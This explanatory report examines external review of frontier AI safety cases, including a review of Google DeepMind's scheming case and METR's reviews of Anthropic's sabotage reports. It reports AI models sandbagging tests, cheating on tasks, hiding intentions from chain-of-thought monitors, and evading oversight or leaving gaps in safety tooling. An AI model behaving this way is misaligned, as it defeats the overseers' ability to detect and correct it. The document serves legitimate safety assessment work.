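# Independent external review of frontier AI safety cases, and what gives its findings force

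## What is a safety case, and what does an outside reviewer add?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers write them for nuclear plants, aircraft and self-driving cars. Since 2024, the companies that train the most capable AI models (frontier developers) have started to write them too, or at least documents that come close. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual sequence. The developer writes the case, someone else reviews it, and then a decision-maker, such as a board of directors or a regulator, decides whether the system goes ahead. Sometimes a regulator both reviews the case and makes the decision.

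Unlike most safety paperwork, a safety case has to argue for an outcome. It must explain why the tests and the standards the product meets are enough to conclude that the risk is acceptable, not just list them. The burden of proof is on the developer. Buhl and colleagues assume the system is unsafe until somebody argues convincingly that it isn't.

### A small example

Corvid, an invented developer, wants to sell access to a new language model. Its *claim* is that the model cannot give serious help to an untrained person who wants to break into a company's computer network. The claim applies for six months and covers access through a chat window and through an interface that lets customers build the model into their own software.

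The *argument* is the reasoning that supports the claim. Corvid reasons that a break-in happens in stages. The attacker finds a weakness, writes code to exploit it, and then spreads through the network without setting off alarms. Untrained people get stuck at the later stages, so Corvid concludes that a model that also fails there gives them no serious help.

The *evidence* comes from 50 practice exercises. The model solved 14 of the 20 easy ones, 3 of the 20 medium ones and none of the 10 hard ones, which cover the later stages of an attack.

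A reviewer now looks for *defeaters*, which are specific doubts that, if true, would break a step in the case. One doubt concerns the exercises. Corvid's testers gave the model a single attempt at each and no tools, whereas a paying customer could connect it to software that runs its code, feeds back the error messages and lets it try again fifty times. The score of zero out of ten may reflect the test conditions more than the model's ability. Another doubt is whether the argument holds even if the scores are accurate. Many intruders never write an exploit, because they trick an employee into handing over a password. A model that can write a thousand persuasive emails in faultless Danish might seriously help such an intruder even if it fails every hard exercise in the set.

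Corvid could respond by rerunning the exercises with tools attached, narrowing the claim to the chat window, or leaving the doubt unresolved. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) that some doubts will remain in a safety-critical case, but they want the developer to assess the risk from each one, tell people about it and explicitly accept it.

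The word "serious" also needs a definition. In a sketch of an AI safety case, Buhl and colleagues define the equivalent term numerically. They call risk unacceptable if the system has a one in ten million chance or more, per year, of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. That threshold is clear, but no set of 50 exercises could come close to demonstrating that a system's risk falls below it. The safety case in their sketch also expires. It allows for a year of expected improvement in the tools and prompts that people use with the model, and for a limited amount of further training, after which the developer must write a new case.

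Corvid argues that the system is safe because it isn't capable enough to do the harm, which the field calls an inability argument. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a template for an inability argument about cyberattacks in December 2024. It called the template a proof of concept and said that a full case would also have to cover such things as the company's safety culture and staff training. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, found a more basic fault in the template. At one point it attaches evidence directly to a claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, with no argument connecting the two. This matters because some doubts, such as the one about Danish emails, are about the argument, and a reviewer can't challenge an argument that nobody has written down.

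### Where safety cases come from

The British nuclear industry was the first to use safety cases formally, in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. In energy, petrochemicals and transport, safety had traditionally meant following set product design rules. Buhl and colleagues trace the move to safety cases to accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, after which critics argued that the rules gave companies little reason to think through the safety of their systems as a whole. The best-known example is offshore oil. A fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, and Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended safety cases for North Sea installations. The aerospace, defence and self-driving car industries also adopted safety cases.

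Safety cases came late to AI. In August 2024 AISI announced a programme of sketching safety cases for models more advanced than any that then existed, and Buhl and colleagues published their account that October. By June 2025 AISI's *Safety Cases* series had covered human control of AI systems and safeguards against misuse. Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote safety cases into their safety frameworks, the published policies in which developers say which risks they test for and what they will do when a model crosses a threshold. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". By November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026)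 counted safety cases among the processes the company had already introduced.

Safety cases have a long history, but Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical research on whether they work. They report that most practitioners think they do, while critics say they give false assurance. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a document written at the end to approve what the company was going to do anyway. Feakins and colleagues think AI is at particular risk of this, because most AI safety cases so far justify a finished model at the moment of release. They point out that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because no crashes were seen in testing. OpenAI's guidelines apply during training, so they at least move the argument earlier.

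### Why the developer's own reading is not enough

People who have spent months building a model and weeks writing the argument for its safety tend to notice whatever supports the argument. Barrett and colleagues, following the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, recommend that reviewers instead try to show that the system is *not* safe. They also suggest that reviewers list the risks themselves before reading the developer's list, since it's hard to think of a missing item after seeing a list that looks complete.

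A company can do some of this review in-house. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (卜), a Chinese press account of OpenAI's training guidelines, describes a dissent report, in which someone other than the author of the safety case looks for flaws in it and separately estimates the risk. The training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. This process seems a real defence against confirmation bias. It does much less about the second problem, financial incentives, because everyone involved works for the company that wants to release the model.

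Commercial interest may affect how a company judges the safety of its own models. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed down over the risks of its forthcoming Astra model, while Anthropic said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that both companies were preparing for expected stock market listings at the time. OpenAI's decision shows that commercial interest doesn't always decide the outcome, and Anthropic's conclusion may have been correct, but a reader who has only the company's document can't tell. One insider's account raises a similar concern, though it is only one person's view. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (October 2026) reported that David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches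 before he resigned, said the sprint from launch to launch left too little room for care. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

Developers also keep much of the evidence behind a safety case confidential, often for good security or commercial reasons. For example, OpenAI has proposed that the industry set capability limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and has published its own models' figures. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek press report, those figures come from the company's internal code and no third party can check them. A reviewer with access under a confidentiality agreement can examine the hidden material and tell everyone else whether it supports the developer's claims.

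An outside reviewer who only reads documents can miss problems too. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, points out that documents describe the system as its designers intended it, which may not be how it runs under stress. Such a reviewer will also miss attacks that someone testing the model directly would find.

### Testing, review, assessment and audit

People use "third-party evaluation" for at least four different activities, so a company can truthfully say it has had one while its audience assumes it had a different kind.

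*Testing a model* means running it on tasks and recording what it does. An outside tester might run Corvid's model on a new set of hacking exercises and report the score. The tester doesn't need to have read Corvid's safety case, or even know it exists.

*External review* starts from the developer's argument and evidence. The reviewer asks whether 0 out of 10 on the hard exercises supports the claim, and would find both of the defeaters above this way. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report in this way, using some non-public material. A risk report is a developer's written argument about how much risk its models pose, and several firms publish nothing closer to a safety case. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has provisions for external review of these reports, separate from its rules on what the reports should contain.

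*Independent assessment* starts from the risk. An assessor would ask how Corvid's models could contribute to a cyberattack by any route, including routes the safety case never mentions, such as Corvid's own staff giving an unreleased model access to internal systems. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an exercise of this kind, for which METR had access to internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists METR's risk assessments, its reviews of developers' risk assessments and its model evaluations separately.

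An *audit* checks whether records or conduct match a fixed standard. Corvid's auditor would check that Corvid tested the same model it sells, and that it ran 50 exercises rather than running 80 and leaving out the 30 with unfavorable results. An auditor can confirm all of this without assessing whether the model is dangerous.

The Frontier Model Forum uses different categories. It classes the review of safety cases as "confirmation" of the developer's work, and testing by the assessor's own methods as "robustness". The second category would also include in-house assessors who are independent enough of the team responsible. A third, "supplementation", covers outsiders who only provide the developer with expertise or extra staff. The Forum does not include auditing.

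Reviews also differ in what they check. A *compliance review* checks whether a developer did what its safety framework says. An *adequacy review* assesses whether the framework or the safety case, even if the developer follows it exactly, keeps risk acceptably low. Suppose Corvid's framework allows release when a model solves fewer than 10% of the hard exercises. A compliance reviewer only has to count the solved exercises, and Corvid passes. An adequacy reviewer would ask why the threshold is 10% and why those exercises were chosen. Buhl and colleagues argue that a safety case must justify the framework as well as show that the developer followed it. The Forum's "confirmation" blurs the two kinds of review, since it covers both whether tests match the company's internal requirements and whether the evidence supports the results. A headline saying that outside experts "confirmed" a company's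 safety work could therefore mean that they judged the risk acceptably low, or only that the company followed its own rules.

### How much force a finding has

Suppose the reviewer concludes that Corvid should rerun its exercises with tools attached before launch. What happens next depends on the arrangement the reviewer works under.

| Grade of force | What the developer must do | What Corvid can do |
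|---|---|---|
| Advisory finding | Nothing; it may lawfully disregard the finding without giving reasons | Read the memo and launch the next morning |
| Published finding | Nothing, but outsiders can read the finding | Launch, with customers and journalists aware of the reviewer's opinion |
| Comply-or-explain duty | Accept the recommendation or state publicly why it rejects it | Rerun the exercises, or publish its reasons for refusing |
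| Hold point | Stop until a named authority gives permission | Wait |

The grades can overlap, since a reviewer may publish a finding that is otherwise only advisory. Publication works through other people's reactions, so it is less effective if the contract gives the developer a redaction right, which lets it remove material from the reviewer's report. A comply-or-explain duty requires a company that rejects a finding to give a reason in its own name, which others can then criticize, but it doesn't prevent a bad decision. OpenAI's dissent report is somewhat similar, except that the training team answers to its own management rather than to the public.

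A hold point should be judged by who its named authority is. OpenAI says that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it goes to customers. These reviews resemble hold points, but the company makes the determinations itself, with possible review by an internal advisory group and oversight by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. In a later proposal, which InfoCom reported in December 2026, OpenAI's leaders said that companies should have to prove their safeguards adequate each time a model is about to pass an agreed capability limit. They left open who would enforce the limits and what part governments might play, so the proposal doesn't yet name an authority that could refuse to let a model proceed.

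A reviewer with no power to stop a deployment can still have a lot of influence if someone with that power must consider the review. Suppose the law bars a regulator from licensing Corvid's model until a panel of five security engineers has reported and the regulator has considered the report. Only the regulator can refuse the licence, but Corvid knows that the regulator will probably ask about the panel's doubts, so it has good reason to rerun those exercises before anyone orders it to. The regulator also has reason to take the panel seriously, because if it grants the licence against the panel's advice and something goes wrong, a court or legislature could find that advice on file. Nuclear regulation has used panels like this for decades. If the same engineers reported to Corvid's product team instead, or reported a week after the launch, they would have to rely on persuasion alone.

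## How does a reviewer test a safety case?

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, the April 2026 paper by Barrett and colleagues, describes step by step how a team reviewed a real safety case. Six people each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months. They had little contact with the developer, Google DeepMind, which explained what it meant by its main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. Apart from that, they worked from published documents. Some of the six had never worked on a safety case before, though co-author Robin Bloomfield helped devise the method they used.

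Under the Assurance 2.0 method, a case passes when no credible doubt remains that could change its conclusion, a standard known as indefeasible confidence. Every step from one claim to the next needs a stated justification, and much of a reviewer's work is finding steps that lack one.

### The argument under review

Google DeepMind published its case in May 2025. It concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developer didn't intend, and it covers the use of Gemini 2.5 Pro inside the company. The headline claim is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". Two premises support it:

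- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks that level of stealth, or it lacks sufficient situational awareness.

Stealth here is the model's ability to get around oversight without anyone noticing. A model has situational awareness if it knows facts about itself and its deployment, uses them to get things done, and seeks out more of them. The argument's first premise is that the model will cause severe harm only if it has both stealth and situational awareness. The second is that it lacks at least one of them. If both premises hold, the model will not cause severe harm. This design is attractive because the company doesn't have to show that the model's goals are good, which is much harder.

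Google DeepMind supports its claim about what harm requires by comparing an AI to its staff. Ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled humans from sabotaging or taking over the company, so an AI under comparable oversight would need to be as stealthy as those few. The company bases its claim about Gemini on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, on which it judged the model too weak to scheme. The reviewers liked that the company had set out its argument clearly, released its tests for others to use and listed some of the defeaters itself.

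### What exactly is the claim?

The reviewers first asked which decision the case was meant to support, but they never found out. The model card, a summary that the company published with the model, cites the case, but the company's later safety framework describes its whole approach to misalignment as exploratory. So the case may have helped someone decide whether staff could use Gemini 2.5 Pro, or it may just have been research. Each reviewer listed purposes the company might have had, and the combined list had 14, from supporting a deployment decision to heading off regulation.

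The reviewers applied the standard for a deployment decision, which affects how much their criticisms should count. The lack of a log of every known hazard is a serious problem when a company releases a dangerous system, but readers don't expect a research paper to include one.

The reviewers also had trouble with the term "severe harm". Google DeepMind had elsewhere described it as incidents that significantly harm humanity, and had left society to set the exact threshold. The reviewers thought that a company claiming to stay below a threshold has to state it. They looked at New York's RAISE Act, an AI safety law, and British government security guidance, then defined severe harm as a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

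The reviewers also had to work out what Google DeepMind meant by the "model". At work, people use a language model together with software that feeds it documents, stores its notes, lets it run code and blocks some of its actions. The reviewers described a system of this kind with 11 components, including the humans who set the tasks and approve the results. Google DeepMind mainly tested one component, the language model, by itself.

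The setting was just as vague. "Internal deployment" could mean use by Google DeepMind's own researchers or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, some of whom maintain Android, Chrome and Search. The company also intended the case to hold for the tested model's immediate successors for four months. During that time, its engineers would be working to make those successors better at planning, creative problem-solving and understanding their circumstances, all abilities that customers want and that a scheming model would need.

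### Other routes to harm

Next, the team worked out for itself how Gemini could cause severe harm, so that it could compare its routes to harm with the company's. It developed four of these routes in detail.

In one route to harm, a misaligned model that helps write the company's safety tools leaves small gaps in them, such as a search pattern that skips certain files. Months later, a more capable successor exploits one of these gaps. Even without misalignment, staff might hand over more and more work to a model that has always been reliable, until they no longer understand their own systems well enough to notice a fault. A model might also cause harm by combining file reads and configuration changes that each look harmless. The remaining route starts with a human mistake. For example, an engineer lets a coding agent change how a live service handles its traffic, a colleague approves the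 change because the automatic checks pass, and Google Cloud goes down for the airlines and hospitals that depend on it.

The team rated stealth and situational awareness as helpful but unnecessary in all three human-error scenarios it wrote. If even one is realistic, a model could pass all of Google DeepMind's tests and still be involved in severe harm. The team called the scenarios moderately plausible, but it couldn't see Google's actual permissions or review procedures, so its judgement gives the company a reason to check rather than a measurement of the risk.

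The reviewers also used these routes to decide how demanding to be, a question that safety engineers call criticality. It depends on how bad the harm would be, how exposed people are to it, and whether anyone could control it once it started. The company had described the harm as severe. Exposure would be high if the whole of Google used the model. Control looked doubtful, since the worry about scheming is that nobody would notice it. For cars or aircraft, this combination calls for formal hazard analysis, numerical risk targets and independent assessment. Of these, the published case contains only an informal hazard analysis, though Google DeepMind may have done further work that it hasn't released.

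### Searching for defeaters

Two reviewers each took one branch of the argument, went through it claim by claim, and then criticised each other's work. They listed 20 defeaters. Google DeepMind had already noted ten of them, including that an AI can act faster than the people overseeing it and that economic pressure might lead a developer to oversee the AI less closely than it oversees its staff. The reviewers objected that the company had neither estimated the risk from each of these ten nor explained why it was acceptable.

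Some of the new defeaters describe how a model could do harm while lacking one of the two abilities. A model without situational awareness might not need it if someone puts the relevant facts in its prompt. A model without stealth might persuade employees to relax the controls, or do harm openly with the support of people who like what it's doing. The reviewers therefore object to the "or" in the premise about Gemini and want the company to show that the model lacks both abilities.

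The "or" is logically sound, because if severe harm requires both abilities, lacking one is enough to prevent it. The examples are better understood as objections to the premise that harm requires both. The recommendation is still a good one, because if a case argued that both abilities were missing, its conclusion would hold even if it were wrong about one of them, or if one ability alone turned out to be enough to cause severe harm.

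The reviewers also looked for past events that contradict the company's theory, and they give two main examples. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes, and it lost over $460 million. In both cases, someone with access to an important system made a change without stealth, and the usual controls failed to stop it.

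These examples are weaker evidence than they first seem. Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold, and both events were accidents, whereas most of Google DeepMind's text is about deliberate, hidden harm. Still, the company's diagram of its argument includes the claim that humans under default oversight can't cause severe harm, and CrowdStrike is a clear counterexample. It also makes the stealth requirement look too strict. If an honest mistake can pass ordinary checks and cost billions, a model that made the same change on purpose might not need exceptional skill at hiding it.

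The evidence for the requirement was also thin. In its diagram, the company attributes the claim about human oversight to "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph in the paper with the analogy to employees. For the claim that harm requires situational awareness, the company cites "expert consensus" but gives only two sources. One of them, a paper by Ngo and colleagues, also discusses several ways an AI could go wrong without situational awareness.

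### Weighing the test results

A model that fails a test of stealth may lack stealth. It may also be bad at planning, or at using the software the test required. To separate these possibilities the reviewers turned to confirmation theory, which compares how likely the evidence would be if a claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence, if the claim is true) / P(evidence, if the claim is false)

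A likelihood ratio of 1 means the evidence doesn't help either way, and a higher ratio supports the claim more strongly. In an example with invented numbers, a model without situational awareness fails a certain test 90% of the time, and a model with it fails 60% of the time because the test often misses the kind of awareness it has. Each failure has a ratio of 1.5 (90% divided by 60%). If a model fails 11 independent tests like this, the ratios multiply to about 86, enough to move someone from even odds to 99% confidence that the model lacks awareness. With only three such tests, the ratios multiply to about 3.4, and the same person reaches 77%.

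The reviewers concluded that Google DeepMind's 11 situational awareness tests amount to about three distinct tests, because nine of them require the model to realise that it can't finish its task without changing a configuration file. Most of the tests also take place in a single session, so they would miss awareness that a model builds up from notes stored over weeks.

The reviewers found two of the five stealth tests very informative. One asks the model to do something subversive and then hide what it did, and the other asks it to phrase prohibited content so that a monitoring system doesn't catch it. Weak performance on a third test, a long exercise in strategic rule-breaking, might only show that the model plans badly. The results of the other two counted slightly against the company. In one, models swayed human decisions 35% to 56% of the time without detection.

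The reviewers gave their verdicts in words, on a five-step scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. For both abilities, they found moderate confirmation that the model did badly on the test tasks, and weak confirmation that it lacks the ability in real use. They didn't publish numbers because the underlying probabilities would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped. The two people who did this work said it made them examine the evidence from new angles, but the results weren't directly useful.

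### Arguing the other side

The last step was to write three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case fails to justify its conclusion, not that Gemini will cause harm.

One counter-case is that a model may sandbag, meaning that it deliberately does worse on tests than it can. A model with situational awareness would have the means and a motive to hide it from a test of situational awareness, so a low score is hard to interpret unless the developer can rule sandbagging out another way. Google DeepMind acknowledged the problem but didn't offer a way to do this. The reviewers add that systems capable of severe harm usually have to be shown to have failure probabilities of around one in a billion. Testing alone won't show this, because it would take about three billion independent trials without a failure to support that figure with 95% confidence.

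The counter-case about human oversight is that an AI can produce more work than people can realistically check, and that people who approve things all day get tired and start to trust the AI. If the AI also helps write the monitoring software, the oversight partly depends on the AI itself.

In the remaining counter-case, the reviewers argue that tests of a product can't justify a deployment decision without evidence about the company behind it. A test result describes one version of a model, and developers keep updating their models. Somebody has to check that the new version behaves like the old one, that nobody has tampered with the tests, and that managers under commercial pressure won't weaken the controls. The reviewers suspect better professional standards for testing would have caught some weaknesses earlier, such as pass marks that Google DeepMind itself called "somewhat arbitrary".

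### What the review left open

The reviewers concluded that the published case had important gaps when judged as support for a high-stakes decision, but they didn't conclude that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. They said the gaps reflect the state of the field more than any special failing at Google DeepMind. They gave no overall level of confidence in the company's claim because they saw little point in estimating one while so many defeaters were unresolved.

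The reviewers spent much of their time reconstructing information the developer could have given them, such as a description of the system. With closer contact, like METR had when it reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, they could have sent the case back early and asked for the missing material. The review also came out too late, 11 months after a case that was supposed to hold for four months.

It's also unclear how much of the elaborate method was necessary. Barrett and colleagues report that many of their later findings were already visible, at least as initial doubts, when the six members first read the paper on their own. Members with more experience of AI and safety engineering spotted more of them. The structured steps usefully turned those doubts into arguments that a developer could answer, but a company with only a week might learn a lot from having three experienced people read the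 safety case. Barrett and colleagues judged their review worthwhile, but they were assessing their own work, and nobody knows how many of the same defeaters another team would have found.

### Did the company follow its own rules?

A team could test Google DeepMind's safety case without learning whether the company complied with its safety framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes how a compliance review would find out. It breaks the design of a review into six questions and suggests three sets of answers. A company can combine answers from different sets.

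| Question | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews? | A Big Four accounting firm | The same, with an AI evaluation firm | The same, with experts in several fields |
| What do they look at? | Documents on how the company intends to govern itself | Those, plus records of procedures and staff interviews | Those, plus daily operations and technical systems |
| How do they judge compliance? | Against the framework as written | Against a short list of specific controls | Against a detailed list of controls |
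| What do outsiders learn? | That a review took place | The overall result, with a summary for selected bodies | A public summary, with details for selected bodies |
| What if the company fails? | No delay to its plans | Certain actions wait until it complies in a few key areas | Certain actions wait until it complies in more key areas |
| When? | Whenever the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

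Safety frameworks contain commitments, such as seeking outside feedback, that almost any behaviour could satisfy, which makes compliance hard to judge. A company can make these commitments checkable by translating each one into controls, which are specific measures that either exist or don't. Homewood and colleagues give the example of keeping a safety case accurate after release. The controls might be that two named people monitor the case, the team meets about it after each release, and someone reviews the threats every quarter. A reviewer then tests a random selection of the controls. The reviewer could also grade whole procedures by maturity, from improvised to fully optimised, although Homewood and colleagues consider this more than a compliance review needs.

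Controls like these make a review more consistent and help the company see what to fix, but they don't address the doubts Barrett and colleagues raised. Two people could monitor Google DeepMind's case every day and meet after every release without asking whether severe harm really requires stealth.

The minimalist version wouldn't even show much about compliance. A reviewer who sees the organisation chart and board minutes can find out who is supposed to do what, but has little way of knowing whether they do it. Interviews help if employees are willing to talk. Homewood and colleagues warn that some may keep quiet because they fear retaliation or see no point in speaking up, and suggest anonymous channels and private interviews.

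### The Nimrod safety case

A review can go badly wrong when the people responsible don't look at the evidence, as happened with the RAF's Nimrod, a military aircraft. On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. According to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, the inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that the accident was avoidable.

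BAE Systems drew up the Nimrod's safety case with a project team at the Ministry of Defence, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. Haddon-Cave's 2009 report, as excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and held QinetiQ partly responsible.

The faults in the Nimrod safety case were easy to find, even for an adviser who wasn't an expert on aircraft fires. BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", according to Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The unfinished ones included a catastrophic fire hazard around a hot-air duct. Yet at handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the project team and QinetiQ the misleading impression that the work was complete and ready for sign-off. With 40%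 of the hazards open, an adviser who picked ten at random would have had less than a 1% chance of finding all ten closed.

At the ministry, the wing commander who signed off the case also "failed to check carefully", in the words quoted by London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The report, as quoted by Bruxelles2 (2009), describes a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, which turned the safety case into paperwork. This assumption partly explains the poor checking. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash* records that BAE Systems responded to the report by saying the cause of the accident would never finally be determined, while QinetiQ promised to learn from the report.

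The Nimrod had a safety case, an independent adviser and an officer's signature, so it would have done well on a checklist of controls. To judge what those controls were worth, a reader would have had to ask what the adviser and the officer had examined.

### Four levels of assurance

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that every audit of an AI company carry a standard label showing how much the auditor trusted the company. They define four AI Assurance Levels, ranging from the lowest, where the auditor largely takes the company's word, to the highest, where the auditor assumes that the company may be trying to cheat.

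| Level | What the auditor gets | What a reader may conclude | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; several versions of one model, with safety filters on or off; some internal information | Standard tests found no glaring problem in this system | Practice may differ from the documents, and skilled users may get more out of the model |
| 2, moderate | Months; unredacted safety cases, samples of training logs, and interviews across the company | The company's own tests can be reproduced, and it followed its procedures where the auditor looked | Problems in places the auditor didn't sample, secret training runs and sophisticated fraud |
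| 3, high | Years; the inner workings of all models, and authority to examine any system or decision | The conclusion is very likely true, and no large training run went undisclosed | Collusion, or tampering with the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous access; tamper-evident records, hardware inspections and unannounced visits by several teams | The company's claims hold even if it has tried hard to deceive | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of |

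Brundage and colleagues estimate that a level 1 audit would cost about $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more, while levels 3 and 4 could cost several million dollars a year. They stress that these are rough guesses. They recommend level 1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, they considered level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible.

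The review of Google DeepMind doesn't reach level 1 on access, because the team didn't run the model and saw no confidential evidence. Yet the team found problems that a level 1 auditor could easily miss. Someone who spends three weeks testing a model for dangerous abilities has no particular reason to ask whether the company is right about which abilities are dangerous. The levels measure how well an auditor can detect error and deception, not how carefully the auditor has thought about the argument. A level 2 audit should involve both, since Brundage and colleagues expect auditors at that level to verify most or all aspects of the company's safety cases.

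Access to a safety case doesn't guarantee a proper review, because the reviewer still has to read the material. QinetiQ, the independent adviser on the safety case for the RAF's Nimrod aircraft, failed to read the reports it was supposed to check.

### Saying how sure the reviewer is

A level of assurance describes how confident the auditor is in a conclusion, whether good or bad. Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor could have high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. A headline about "high assurance" therefore doesn't by itself mean that a model is safe.

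Other industries already grade confidence, usually as "limited" or the stronger "reasonable" assurance. Homewood and colleagues mention a finer scale for compliance reviews, from "not at all confident" to "fully confident" that the company has kept a commitment, but say reviewers rarely use it. Most reviewers give a pass, a fail, or a middle grade for partial compliance. A pass or fail is easy to read but doesn't show how much the reviewer had to guess. When a commitment is too vague to check or the information is missing, a reviewer can report that compliance is impossible to determine.

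The review of Google DeepMind suggests attaching confidence to individual claims instead of the whole case. With ratings such as "moderate" for the test results and "weak" for real use, a decision-maker can see where the argument loses strength, and therefore what new evidence would help most. Barrett and colleagues also want developers to say which parts of a case they consider weakest, and advise reviewers to write down their own answer before reading the developer's.

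Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the model version, safety settings and type of deployment each finding depends on, and want the finding to lapse when one of these changes significantly. They also think auditors should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do, if a company refuses access without a good reason.

A finding about Corvid, the invented developer, might then read like this. The reviewer has moderate confidence that the March version of the model can't complete the hard exercises when given tools, and weak confidence that untrained customers would get no serious help from it. The reviewer ran the exercises independently but took Corvid's word about how it trained the model. The finding lapses if Corvid retrains the model or gives it new tools. Such a finding is harder to publicize than "independently reviewed", but a regulator or a customer could act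 on it.

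## What have outside reviews of developers' risk reports found, and what changed?

Few developers' risk arguments have had a published outside review. Apart from the review of Google DeepMind's safety case, most published reviews are by METR and cover Anthropic. METR lists three reviews of Anthropic's risk reports (October 2025, March 2026 and May 2026) and one of OpenAI's methodology for its gpt-oss models. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, has also piloted a review of a chapter on chemical and biological weapons.

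METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about the risk all three times. Its opinion of the reasoning got worse with each review.

### The pilot review of October 2025

Anthropic's pilot report covered sabotage, in which an AI model uses its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions and so makes a later catastrophe more likely. The company claimed this risk was very low but not negligible for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It examined nine routes to catastrophe, such as hiding weaknesses in code or poisoning the training data of future models. It also argued more generally that Opus 4 was unreliable on long, complex tasks, couldn't dependably hide its reasoning during them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

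For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), a small team read the full report, an internal critique by Anthropic staff and samples of test data. The team also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions about the models. Several concerned the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Monitors check this reasoning for signs of bad intentions, but they may find nothing if training has taught the model to leave those signs out.

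Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. Anthropic then revised parts of the report.

In this case an outside question exposed a factual mistake that the developer hadn't noticed and that affected one of the report's main claims. The question may also have affected training. METR had advised Anthropic to avoid unnecessary pressure on the models' reasoning, and Anthropic suggested steps in that direction for future models. But the problem continued. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) says Anthropic's August 2026 report disclosed that chain-of-thought reasoning had been exposed to grading pressure "quite a lot".

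An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The published version lists 3 and 9, largely because Anthropic addressed many of the others. METR's main remaining worry was that a model could learn not to put bad intentions into words, or could recognise a test without mentioning it. METR also discounted Anthropic's evidence that auditors had caught models that researchers had deliberately given hidden flaws, because those flaws were so broad and easy to trigger that catching them showed little about subtler ones.

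*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) described the exercise as practice for possible future obligations. It was published alongside METR's review and the internal review. The models were already in use, so no release depended on METR's conclusions.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and sabotage

Anthropic made much the same claim about Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It released the report late on 10 February, according to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026), and METR started its official review the next day. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR added that it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

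METR's biggest objection was to Anthropic's tests for bad goals. Many of them used artificial scenarios, and a model may behave better when it recognises that a scenario is artificial. METR also knew of misbehaviour that the tests had missed. None of it was severe, but tests that miss small problems may miss large ones too. In its own measurements of how long a task the models could handle, METR also found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, against 5 for its predecessor, though it had not checked the two models in identical ways. For these reasons, METR said it was "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals.

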